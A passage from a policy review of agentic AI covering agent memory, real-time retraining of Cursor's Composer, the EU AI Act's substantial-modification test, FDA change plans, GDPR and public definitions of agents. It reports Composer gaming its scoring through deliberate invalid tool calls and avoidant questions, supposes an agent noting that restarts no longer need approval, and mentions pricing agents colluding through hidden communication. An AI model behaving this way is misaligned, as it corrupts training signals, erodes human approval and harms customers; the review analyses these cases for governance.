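Agents can also lose important information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that compresses months of work into a short summary and loses rarely used configuration values. An agent that manages servers might lose the one line explaining why it must never restart a certain machine during a backup.

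One possible safeguard is to check the retrieved notes before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97 to 98% of memory-related violations, but judging by its other scores, roughly half its alarms were false. An operator could respond to an alarm by running the request without memory, which would limit the harm from false alarms. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping as little memory as possible and making it easy to review and revoke. It also cautions that research on poisoned and leaking memories doesn't establish how common these failures are in deployed systems.

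### Weights that change in use

Chen and colleagues describe the weights of deployed models as still largely static, but one exception is Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science) describes how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions. The company collects signals such as whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

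In a comparison with real users, edits from the retrained model survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring after monitoring showed that the number of edits was falling.

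This evidence comes from a real product, but the problems it describes affect usefulness more than safety. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit works like a bug report. That is reasonable for failures that annoy users, but user feedback wouldn't help with a shortcut that users like and that harms someone else, such as skipping a slow security check. The simulated refund agent likewise went wrong because its customer was satisfied.

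Liu and colleagues have developed a way to make weight updates reversible. The models they use store each weight as one of 16 codes, so many slightly different values round to the same code. If the codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. Their method might move a weight from 0.2 to 0.23 but never past 0.25. Rounding the weights then recovers the original file exactly, and the update is stored in a separate file that the operator can remove.

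In tests on published models, this method stored 83 to 99% of a set of new facts. But the updated model behaves differently from the original, and Liu and colleagues expressly do not claim that the original's validation applies to it. After one series of updates, the score on a commonsense test fell by 13.7 points. With this method, then, the operator can reliably restore the certified version but still has to test the updated one. The experiments concerned factual knowledge, so the effect of such updates on an agent's refusals is still unknown.

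### The EU's test for modified systems

The European Union's AI Act deals with change through the concept of *substantial modification*. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider has to show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

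- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

The Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. It also requires providers of such systems to address *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

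No provider has yet had to meet these requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed them days before they were due to apply. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems already on the market can be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

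Most server agents would not be high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, but within that area the Act covers only safety components. An agent that keeps an online shop running would be unlikely to qualify. Suppose instead that the agent is a safety component at an internet exchange, where many networks connect, and that its provider had it assessed as a system that asks an engineer before every restart.

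After engineers approve every request for a month, the agent adds a note to its memory that restarts of one service no longer need approval. The provider had planned for notes about faults, but not about permissions. If the approval rule exists only in the prompt, the agent may now ignore it. That would affect human oversight, so the note would probably count as a substantial modification. But if ordinary code blocks every unapproved restart, the note doesn't affect oversight and probably doesn't count.

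Suppose the provider retrains the agent's model each month on repairs that engineers approved, and the initial assessment described the data, the tests and the acceptable range of results. An update whose results stay within that range is not a substantial modification. If an update makes the agent faster but also makes it request approval less often than the plan allows, the exemption no longer applies, and the provider would have to reassess the system before releasing it.

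The weight update may change far more of the agent's behaviour, but it is easier to classify because it arrives as a single release that the provider can test. The note appears unpredictably on a customer's machine, and no person decided to write it. Under the Act, a customer who substantially modifies a system can become its new provider, but it is unclear who would have modified a system changed by such a note. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, finds a similar gap in a neighbouring rule, which suits deliberate changes of purpose better than purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour.

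CERRE also considers a recruitment system that ranks job applicants. Routine retraining on recent applications, a newer underlying model or a lower cut-off for the shortlist could each change the risk. Whether these changes count as substantial modifications depends largely on what the provider anticipated in the initial assessment, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it. A plan that only promised improvement with experience could cover almost anything, so the exemption's value depends on the limits and tests in the plan. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

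Even a precise plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after surgery, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimates. A planned update makes the risk system more accurate. The monitoring system now receives estimates outside the range its makers tested, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

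### Plans that a regulator authorises in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

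According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. A manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, require a minimum detection rate on scans not used in training, and assess whether results on older scanners could get worse.

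The main difference from the EU rule is that the FDA examines the plan, whereas under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An outside regulator is more likely than a provider to object to a vague plan, but reviewing every plan takes time and expertise.

A company could write such a plan for a server agent, though it isn't obliged to. The plan could specify what kinds of notes the agent may keep, which actions they may influence and which tests the agent must pass as they accumulate, even though it couldn't list every future note. Tests of performance alone would not be enough, since the rearranged workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiments was better at coding but worse at refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues also recommend recording every self-modification in an unalterable log, testing changes before they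 go live and keeping a version of the whole agent that the operator can restore.

### Personal data in an agent's memory

An agent's notes often contain information about people. A server agent might record that a customer's account triggers a fault and include the customer's email address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act.

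CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), which the French advisory council on AI prepared jointly with the data protection authority CNIL, points out that each agent in a system may have its own persistent memory as well as a share in a common one. CIANum considers the GDPR's principles essential but sees several of them coming under strain:

- *Purpose limitation*: An organisation has to collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse it incompatibly. An agent that does many kinds of work can easily carry data from one purpose to another.
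- *Storage limitation*: An organisation may keep data only as long as it needs it, but scattered memories make retention periods hard to control.
- *Accuracy*: Copies in different memories can become outdated or contradict one another.
- *Erasure*: People can ask an organisation to delete their data, but may not know which agent collected it, where it went or whom to ask.

In CIANum's example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily tell whether the agent's memories still contain the information, and if they do, the agent may use it again. CIANum recommends separating agents' memories so that data does not accumulate.

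The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, reached similar conclusions in 81 pages of guidance that, according to Alston & Bird, it published in February 2026. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* reports that AEPD distinguishes working memory, for the current task, from management memory, for long-term learning. Both can contain personal data and need controls. A company therefore can't satisfy the GDPR just by clearing an agent's management memory if the working memory from a long job still holds customers' details.

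Deleting data can conflict with safety. An unalterable log helps engineers trace how an agent went wrong, but if it copies every note, it also keeps personal data that someone may be entitled to have erased. Recording when a note changed and who approved it, without copying its text, would reduce the conflict but make investigations less complete. Personal data is even harder to delete once it has been used in a weight update. Liu and colleagues' method lets an operator remove a whole update, but not just one customer's details in it.

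### Whether the rules miss agents with fixed weights

Osmond and Jego's frozen-weights objection might seem to apply to these rules too, and if it does, they would miss most current agents.

The objection is weak against the EU's test for substantial modification, which concerns changes to the system and doesn't mention weights. CERRE's recruitment example includes a shift in risk caused by new settings alone, without any change to code or training data. A new tool, a rewritten prompt or a different model could also count as a substantial modification. Data protection law depends even less on weights, because a name in a text file is personal data however the agent uses it.

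The argument that notes don't count as learning is stronger against the rule on feedback loops, which covers only systems that "continue to learn". If the argument holds, a frozen model with persistent memory falls outside the rule. Yet the refund agent was in a feedback loop. It gave a refund, received a good rating, stored the experience and gave more refunds. A regulator could close this gap by clarifying that a system continues to learn if stored experience changes its later behaviour, even if its weights stay the same.

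The larger gap is in which systems the rules cover, and has little to do with learning. The EU's test covers only high-risk systems and the FDA's plans cover only medical devices, so an ordinary company's server agent can change a great deal without either applying. The company can still use Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method voluntarily. Each month, it could copy the agent's notes, run the January tests with and without them, and investigate before the next restart if the answers have changed.

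## Definitions used by public bodies and what they cover

Public bodies define agentic AI differently. Some would include a company's server-maintenance agent, some reserve the term for several agents working together, and some regulators consider only what the agent does. Most of these definitions are not legally binding, but people who draft laws borrow from them. For example, the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

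### What the OECD found in existing definitions

In its February 2026 review, the OECD identified the features most common in existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, and matched them to the elements of its definition of an AI system. That definition describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. AI systems also vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

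PPC Land reports the results for 18 sources on AI agents:

- *Objectives* and *outputs* appear in all 18, and the outputs are typically actions.
- *Autonomy* appears in most of them.
- *Influence on the environment* and *adaptiveness* appear often but not always.
- *Inference* also appears often, though many sources only imply it.
- *Data and input* appear in four.

The features that every source mentions are also found in AI systems that aren't agents. A spam filter, for example, has an objective and produces outputs. It differs from an agent mainly in that it labels a message, whereas an agent might answer the message or delete the account that sent it. The comparison is also limited because its elements come from a definition of AI systems in general. That definition doesn't mention tools, planning or memory, so counting the elements can't show how many of the sources require an agent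 to have any of these.

The number of sources that include adaptiveness matters to the dispute over whether a definition should require learning. If some leave it out, such a definition is narrower than common usage. But a single count can't distinguish between the different things people mean by adapting.

The OECD itself describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that sense and affect their surroundings, use tools to reach particular goals and "adapt to changing inputs and contexts". The adaptation requirement is weak, since the server agent with fixed weights meets it by choosing a different query after an unexpected result.

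The OECD also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which even a thermostat has. Agency is the capacity for independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation. The server agent pursues a goal that a user gave it, so it fits the OECD's description of an AI agent but, strictly speaking, has no agency.

### One agent or several

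The OECD uses "agentic AI" to mean more than a single AI agent. Its summary of the review, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, says the term generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods. These systems work in less predictable environments and need little supervision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same distinction. It treats AI agents as single systems and says agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The European Commission has been less consistent. Osmond and Jego quote a 2025 Commission report that calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system", but the Commission's FAQ, which Darous quotes, says only that people sometimes use the term for configurations of several agents.

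Darous concludes that institutions generally agree on the multi-agent meaning, but his own examples suggest less agreement. The Spanish data protection authority refers to "one or more agents", and the French advisory council CIANum doesn't distinguish agents from agentic AI at all. Similarly, Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French computer science institute, finds multi-agent collaboration in all four definitions it quotes, but two of them don't mention it. The paper later describes coordination as a feature of "more advanced configurations".

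There is a reasonable case for a separate term. Researchers studied multi-agent systems for decades before language models, and a group of agents can do things that none of its members can. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from a forum of four British regulators, gives the example of a system that arranges travel. A supervisor agent starts the flight-booking agents only after other agents have booked the accommodation, and it can change the plan if a hotel is full. Anyone investigating a bad booking has to look at the messages between the agents as well as each agent's work.

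Osmond and Jego call the multi-agent definition a "categorical error". They point out that a single model in a loop, with permission to run code and write to a live database, can do serious harm without communicating with any other model. Several models that only exchange messages, with no tools, may affect nothing outside their conversation. Because the capacity for harm depends on the tools and the loop, they think agentic AI should not be defined by the number of models.

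The OECD may use a word as it likes if it says what it means, so calling its usage an "error" is too strong. The objection works much better as a warning about rules. If a legislature required an off-switch for "agentic AI" and copied the OECD's meaning, the rule would exempt a single server agent that could wipe a database but cover two agents that together sorted a mailbox.

The number of agents is also easy to change. A developer could split the server agent into an investigator, a repairer and a checker, all running on the same model with the same permissions. They could run the same commands on the server as before, but the product would now count as agentic AI. Another developer could merge three agents into one with a longer set of instructions, and the product would no longer count. The other features in the OECD's description don't depend on the number of agents either, since one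 agent can break down a task and work on it for days, while a pair may finish a simple job in seconds under constant supervision.

Coordination does add its own dangers. DRCF warns that errors can cascade from agent to agent and that poor transparency then makes it hard to establish who is responsible. Inria adds that an agent's small departure from what the user wanted can grow as other agents build on it, and that it may be impossible to reproduce what happened. In the server example, a single model might have recognized that its diagnosis was a guess. With the work split, the repairer might treat the investigator's guess as a finding, and the checker might confirm only that the repairer followed the investigator's advice.

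Agents that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. The DRCF describes pricing agents that reach collusive outcomes without being instructed to, possibly through hidden communication. If two rival shops each used such an agent, customers could pay more even though each agent's pricing seemed sensible when examined alone.

The OECD's definition would probably miss collusion between rival shops' agents, because they do not form one co-ordinated system with a complex objective. It would probably also miss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the OECD's paper mentions as an early example of agents interacting on a large scale. DRCF's definition fits better because it describes agentic AI as systems of agents that "behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives", and DRCF says that such interaction can occur with or without an explicit overall goal. A rule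 about collusion needs to cover agents that affect one another, whoever owns them, while a rule about deleting databases needs to cover a single agent.

### Eleven definitions and their faults

Osmond and Jego base their objection on a survey of eleven frameworks, which they compared with the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They found four recurring faults, one of which is equating agentic AI with the use of several agents. Two others, treating autonomy as a matter of levels and mistaking stored text for learning, are only partly faults.

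The remaining fault, which Osmond and Jego consider the most widespread, is *anthropomorphism*, or describing software in terms of human thought. New South Wales says agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". New Zealand's business ministry says agentic AI designs its own workflow. Osmond and Jego argue that a language model predicts text and ordinary code turns that text into actions. They worry that regulators who believe a machine exercises judgement will try to govern that judgement and neglect the machine's permissions, which people can inspect.

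This is sound advice about what to inspect. If an agent reads personal data it didn't need, the quickest question to answer is who gave it access. But Osmond and Jego overstate the case when they say that an agent's purpose can be too wide only because of its programming. The agent can act only through the tools its developers gave it, but those tools may allow thousands of actions that nobody had in mind. Words such as "planning" are also hard to avoid. Their own proposed definition includes "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Someone can say that a program plans without believing that it is conscious, as engineers have done for decades.

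The survey is less complete than its count of eleven frameworks suggests. Two of them are an academic working paper on AI that follows treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, neither of which is used to regulate. For Singapore, Osmond and Jego used a general AI framework from 2020, although the government had issued one for agentic AI two months before they finished. For NIST, they used the 2023 risk framework rather than the January 2026 request that defines AI agent systems. These newer definitions avoid some of the faults. For instance, NIST's includes the scaffold and the tools.

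Osmond and Jego blame the faults mainly on a lack of engineers among the drafters. The OECD's 2026 review fits this explanation poorly. It adopted the multi-agent meaning even though, according to PPC Land, its contributors included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it. The OECD more likely chose that meaning because it set out to record usage, and many people use the term that way.

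### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act doesn't define agentic AI, so it covers agents only as AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD's definition has much the same elements.

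The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A recommender that retrains itself and a server agent with fixed weights are therefore both AI systems, and the definition can be applied without deciding whether a file of notes counts as learning. Autonomy is required, but a modest amount is enough. The Act's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, describe it as some degree of independence from human involvement. A chatbot has that because no person composes its answers.

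The inference requirement excludes more systems than the autonomy requirement does. According to the recitals, the definition should not cover systems that run only on rules that people wrote. This excludes the thermostat and the backup script, no matter how long they run unattended.

Osmond and Jego object that such a broad definition puts chatbots and agents in one category. That would be a serious problem if every AI system had the same duties, but most of the Act's heavier duties depend on how people use a system. A chatbot that screens job applicants can have more obligations than an agent that restarts an online shop's servers. However, an agent with a dangerous set of permissions may face few specific requirements if its purpose is ordinary.

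The Commission's FAQ describes agents more narrowly than the Act describes AI systems. An AI agent must be able to process information from its environment and act on it in ways that may influence that environment, for example by making function calls. A chatbot without tools would probably not meet this description, but that wouldn't exempt it from any of the Act's duties, because they don't refer to agents.

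Osmond and Jego also think the Act's division between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it, doesn't work when a company puts someone else's open model in an agent loop and gives it access to a customer database. But the Act covers this case fairly well, because a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another firm made the model. The division is harder to apply when several firms assemble an agent, with one supplying the loop, another the tools and a third the permissions.

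The objection about *intended purpose* is more persuasive. Under the Act, this means the use a provider intends for a system, and an agent given a broad goal may take steps the provider never considered. The provider could still state a purpose, as a taxi firm can without listing its drivers' routes, but the purpose of a general-purpose agent may be too broad to distinguish between its uses. An agent with a command line may read logs in the morning and screen job applicants in the afternoon, and "helping with office work" would describe both.

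### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore released a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. It defines agentic AI systems as systems that use AI agents and "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework states that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents usually have some independence in planning and acting over multiple steps to achieve "a user-defined goal".

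Under the definition, a system must have latitude in how it does its job, but it need not learn or be free to choose its goals. This differs from much of the academic literature. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agentic AI and found that many relied on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy, which concerns independence from the designer.

Singapore's framework gives searching the web and creating files as examples of actions. Searching counts even if it changes nothing, so an agent that reads logs every night and decides which to open next would qualify. NIST's inquiry would exclude that agent unless it could make lasting changes outside itself. Singapore's broader definition suits a framework that also addresses what agents might find and reveal, but it covers many AI research assistants.

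Raji and Bashir describe this framework as apparently the only formal one for agentic AI when they wrote. That claim is doubtful even for January, because New South Wales had published its guidance on AI agents three months earlier. The six cyber agencies published their own in May.

British regulators disagree about what agentic AI means. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has four members: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint paper defines AI agents as increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect real-world environments, and agentic AI as systems of such agents. Their definition covers agents built on any kind of algorithm, even recommender systems, but excludes systems that only retrieve information. The ICO, writing for itself,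 says that developers create agentic AI when they integrate language models or other foundation models with tools.

The server agent therefore counts as agentic AI under the ICO's definition but only as an AI agent under the joint paper's. A group of recommenders that affect one another is agentic under the joint paper's definition but probably not under the ICO's. The DRCF says it isn't trying to agree a common definition, but it does offer a five-level scale. The law firm Ashurst lists the levels as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, the last two being largely theoretical.

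The disagreement has caused little harm so far because the regulators don't rely on the term. All four hold that existing law already applies to agents, and they repeated this for personal agents in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (October 2026).

The FCA took the same approach a month later in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), its guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that companies should assess what their agents actually do. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's authorisation.

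One agent might explain how different loans work, while another with the same model compares a customer's options and arranges the borrowing. The second may need authorisation for credit broking, whether its maker calls it an agent, an assistant or a search tool. If an update let the first agent submit applications, it could become a regulated service too. The FCA says it will keep assessing products as they change.

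Authorised firms stay responsible for their agents, including ones they buy from others. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs. They should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. This means finding out whether they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has consented to, and deciding whether to accept a payment that the agent orders. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports a further message on 30 November that agents need clear limits, along with examples of good and poor practice.

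This avoids arguments about definitions, but only because Parliament has already defined payment services, credit broking and financial advice. A regulator of server maintenance would have no such definitions to use.

### Six systems under four definitions

The table applies the EU's definition of an AI system, the OECD's and DRCF's descriptions of an AI agent, and Singapore's definition of agentic AI.

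| System | EU: AI system | OECD: AI agent | DRCF: AI agent | Singapore: agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, people wrote its rule | No, if agents must infer | Arguably, if a simple rule counts as AI | No, it doesn't plan |
| Nightly backup script | No, people wrote its rules | No | No, it decides nothing | No |
| Recommender retrained on clicks | Yes | Doubtful, it only suggests | Yes | No, it doesn't plan several steps |
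| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Doubtful, it only answers | No | No, it can't act |
| Server agent with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same agent with memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four definitions include both server agents, and none distinguishes the one with memory from the one without. The EDPS might distinguish them, since Osmond and Jego report that it lists persistent memory, for learning and correcting errors, among the characteristics of agentic AI. Even so, the agent with memory wouldn't qualify as agentic AI, because it works alone. None of the six systems is agentic AI in the OECD's or DRCF's sense either, because they all work alone.

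The definitions differ most on the recommender. DRCF includes it because its paper covers systems that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, and choosing what millions of people see can reasonably count as an action. Singapore leaves it out because a recommender doesn't plan. Each choice makes sense for the body that made it. Competition and consumer regulators have good reason to care about a system that steers purchases, whether or not it plans, while a framework for supervising multi-step work is of little use to the maker of a recommender.

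Disagreement about whether a chatbot is an agent more often comes from loose language, such as the phrase "conversational agent." Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* mentions that the broadest sense of "agent" can include even email auto-replies, and by that standard thermostats and backup scripts would also count.

### Agency in the arrangement

All of these definitions ask what a piece of software is or can do. In its March 2026 brief on agentic AI in defence, CSIS proposes that governments ask a different question, about how a system changes the organisation that uses it. It distinguishes three views of where agency lies:

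- On the *internalist* view, agency belongs to a bounded technical system. Officials who hold it test the model and add technical safeguards.
- On the *embodied* view, agency lies in a system's interaction with its surroundings. An undersea vehicle has to prove itself in real currents, and officials certify the conditions in which it may operate.
- On the *relational* view, agency comes from the arrangement of technology, people and institutions. Officials look at who delegates what to the system, how staff use its outputs and who answers for the result.

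CSIS prefers the relational view for defence. Its example is a planning assistant that a military organisation buys as a simple tool. Staff begin to build their plans around its recommendations and stop debating alternatives. When a plan fails, nobody can say whether the officers or the system made the decision. A test of the software alone might have found nothing wrong, because the software produced the intended outputs.

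The view also explains how the same server agent can have more influence in one company than in another, which a list of its tools would not show. Suppose the agent can only recommend repairs. In one company, an experienced engineer reads each recommendation and rejects a third of them. In another, a junior technician has ten minutes to act on each alert and no authority to overrule the system. On the OECD's scale, the agent has no action autonomy in either company, but in the second it effectively decides what happens to the servers.

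CSIS turns this into six questions to ask of each system. They ask where the system sits in the workflow, what it can start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, who is responsible when it acts, how earlier design choices shape its outputs, and which human routines it disrupts. The answers would classify the system, and CSIS wants three changes to follow:

1. Defence agencies would classify every new program that involves planning, acting or tool use. NIST, the Pentagon's AI office and the White House budget office would design the scheme together.
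2. Suppliers would provide *agent capability sheets*, which place a product in the agreed categories. Tools that only advise could have lighter tests. Agents with high autonomy and access to critical systems would go through realistic scenarios, simulated attacks and exercises with the staff who will use them.
3. Agencies would keep model tests and platform certification, but as parts of a broader check on how the system affects decisions and responsibility.

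The questions about workflow, approvals and responsibility are practical, and an organisation could answer them in an afternoon. Those about design history and human routines are vaguer, and two officials might answer them quite differently. A supplier can list an agent's tools, but only the buyer knows how much time the technician will have and who can overrule the system. The supplier can therefore answer about half the questions on a capability sheet, and the buyer has to complete the rest after deciding how to use the product.

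The relational view is limited as the basis for a law because, if agency depends on the arrangement, the same product could be agentic in one office and not in the next, and its maker couldn't tell in advance which rules applied. Spreading agency over designers, commanders and institutions could also leave an organisation with nobody to hold responsible, which CSIS tries to prevent by requiring a name for each responsibility. The view works best for an organisation deciding how to use a system it is about to buy, which is the purpose CSIS had in mind.

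### What a loose label costs

CSIS argues that suppliers can profit from vague terms by calling basic automation an "agent" to charge more for it, or by calling a powerful system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. It gives no figures for how often either happens, but individual cases are not hard to find.

The Bank of Singapore claimed that its agentic report-writing tool could "independently start tasks", but Osmond and Jego point out that it waits for someone to upload documents. It may well choose its own steps after that, so "agentic" might be a fair description even though the claim about starting tasks is not. ChatGPT's first custom "agents" are a clearer case of mislabelling, since they did little more than store instructions. McKinsey applies the term even more broadly, telling readers that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has probably encountered a rudimentary AI agent, whereas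 IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots.

The opposite mistake, approving a system because its label sounds harmless, is more dangerous. OpenClaw is a framework for "personal assistants", which suggests simple tasks like managing a calendar, but its agents can have unrestricted access to a command line, as they did in Shapira and colleagues' study. The term may not have been meant to mislead, but a manager who approved assistants and restricted agents would have approved these systems.

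Vague definitions of agentic AI are a particular risk for public buyers. If a defence agency asks for "agentic capabilities" without further detail, one company can offer a chatbot with a search function and another a system that places orders with suppliers. Both nominally meet the requirement, but the agency can't sensibly compare their prices, and a test designed for the chatbot wouldn't check whether the other system places the wrong order.

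Loose wording also undermines the statistics governments use to decide whether agents need attention. Raji and Bashir cite KPMG figures that put the share of organisations with deployed agents at 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. Inria cites a PwC survey from May 2025 in which 79% of executives said their companies were already using AI agents in some capacity. Adoption can't have risen to 79% and then fallen to 42% within a few months. The surveys asked different people, and using agents "in some capacity" is easier than deploying them, but respondents could also decide for themselves what counted as an agent.

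Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, did better by defining AI agents in its survey as autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal or no direct human intervention. PPC Land reports that about half of the respondents used agents or planned to. Respondents still had to judge how much intervention was minimal, and the figure is hard to compare with the others because it combines users with people who only planned to use agents.

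### One shared definition or several

These problems are the best argument for a single definition. A company could classify its product once, buyers could compare offers, and surveys would measure the same thing. CSIS adds that allied countries could align their standards. A shared definition would be particularly useful where several regulators deal with one product. DRCF's example is a retail assistant that could raise questions of data protection, network security, finance, online safety and consumer law. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* points out that regulators who each cover one sector were not set up to coordinate on such products.

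But a shared definition would solve less of that problem than it seems to. The retail assistant's maker has to satisfy five sets of rules because the assistant handles data, takes payments and influences purchases, and those rules would still apply if all the regulators agreed on what to call the assistant.

The rules also need to cover different things. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes a draft American bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require a consumer's agent with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means serving its user loyally. For that purpose, the agent's access to someone's accounts matters, but whether it learns and how many models it contains do not. A data protection authority has to consider the notes an agent stores, even if the agent can't buy anything. A competition authority has to consider pricing systems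 that interact, some of which don't plan and have no language model. A single definition broad enough for all of these rules would also cover recommenders, chatbots and perhaps thermostats, so each rule would need its own exceptions. A narrow definition would exclude the systems that at least one authority most needs to cover.

Separate definitions are therefore better for deciding which systems a rule covers, as long as nobody reuses one rule's definition in another just because both use the word "agentic". For example, a definition that covers only multi-agent systems would be a reasonable starting point for research on cascading errors, but in a law on unauthorised payments it would exempt a single agent that can make payments.

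Public bodies could still share the facts their definitions rely on. The OECD suggests that later work might sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, and CSIS's capability sheet would record some of the same information. The maker of the server agent could state that it is a single agent that uses a language model, that it can edit files in one directory, that it needs an engineer's approval for restarts, and that it keeps notes between jobs. A security agency would look at the file access and restart approvals, and a data protection authority would look at the notes. The FCA could ignore the agent until someone gave it access to customers' money.

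Even this would take some agreement. "High autonomy" means different things on different scales, so a sheet that reported only a level would recreate the confusion it was meant to remove. A list of which actions need approval and who gives it would be more useful. Officials could check the list against the agent's settings, and a supplier would find it harder to interpret loosely than the word "agentic".
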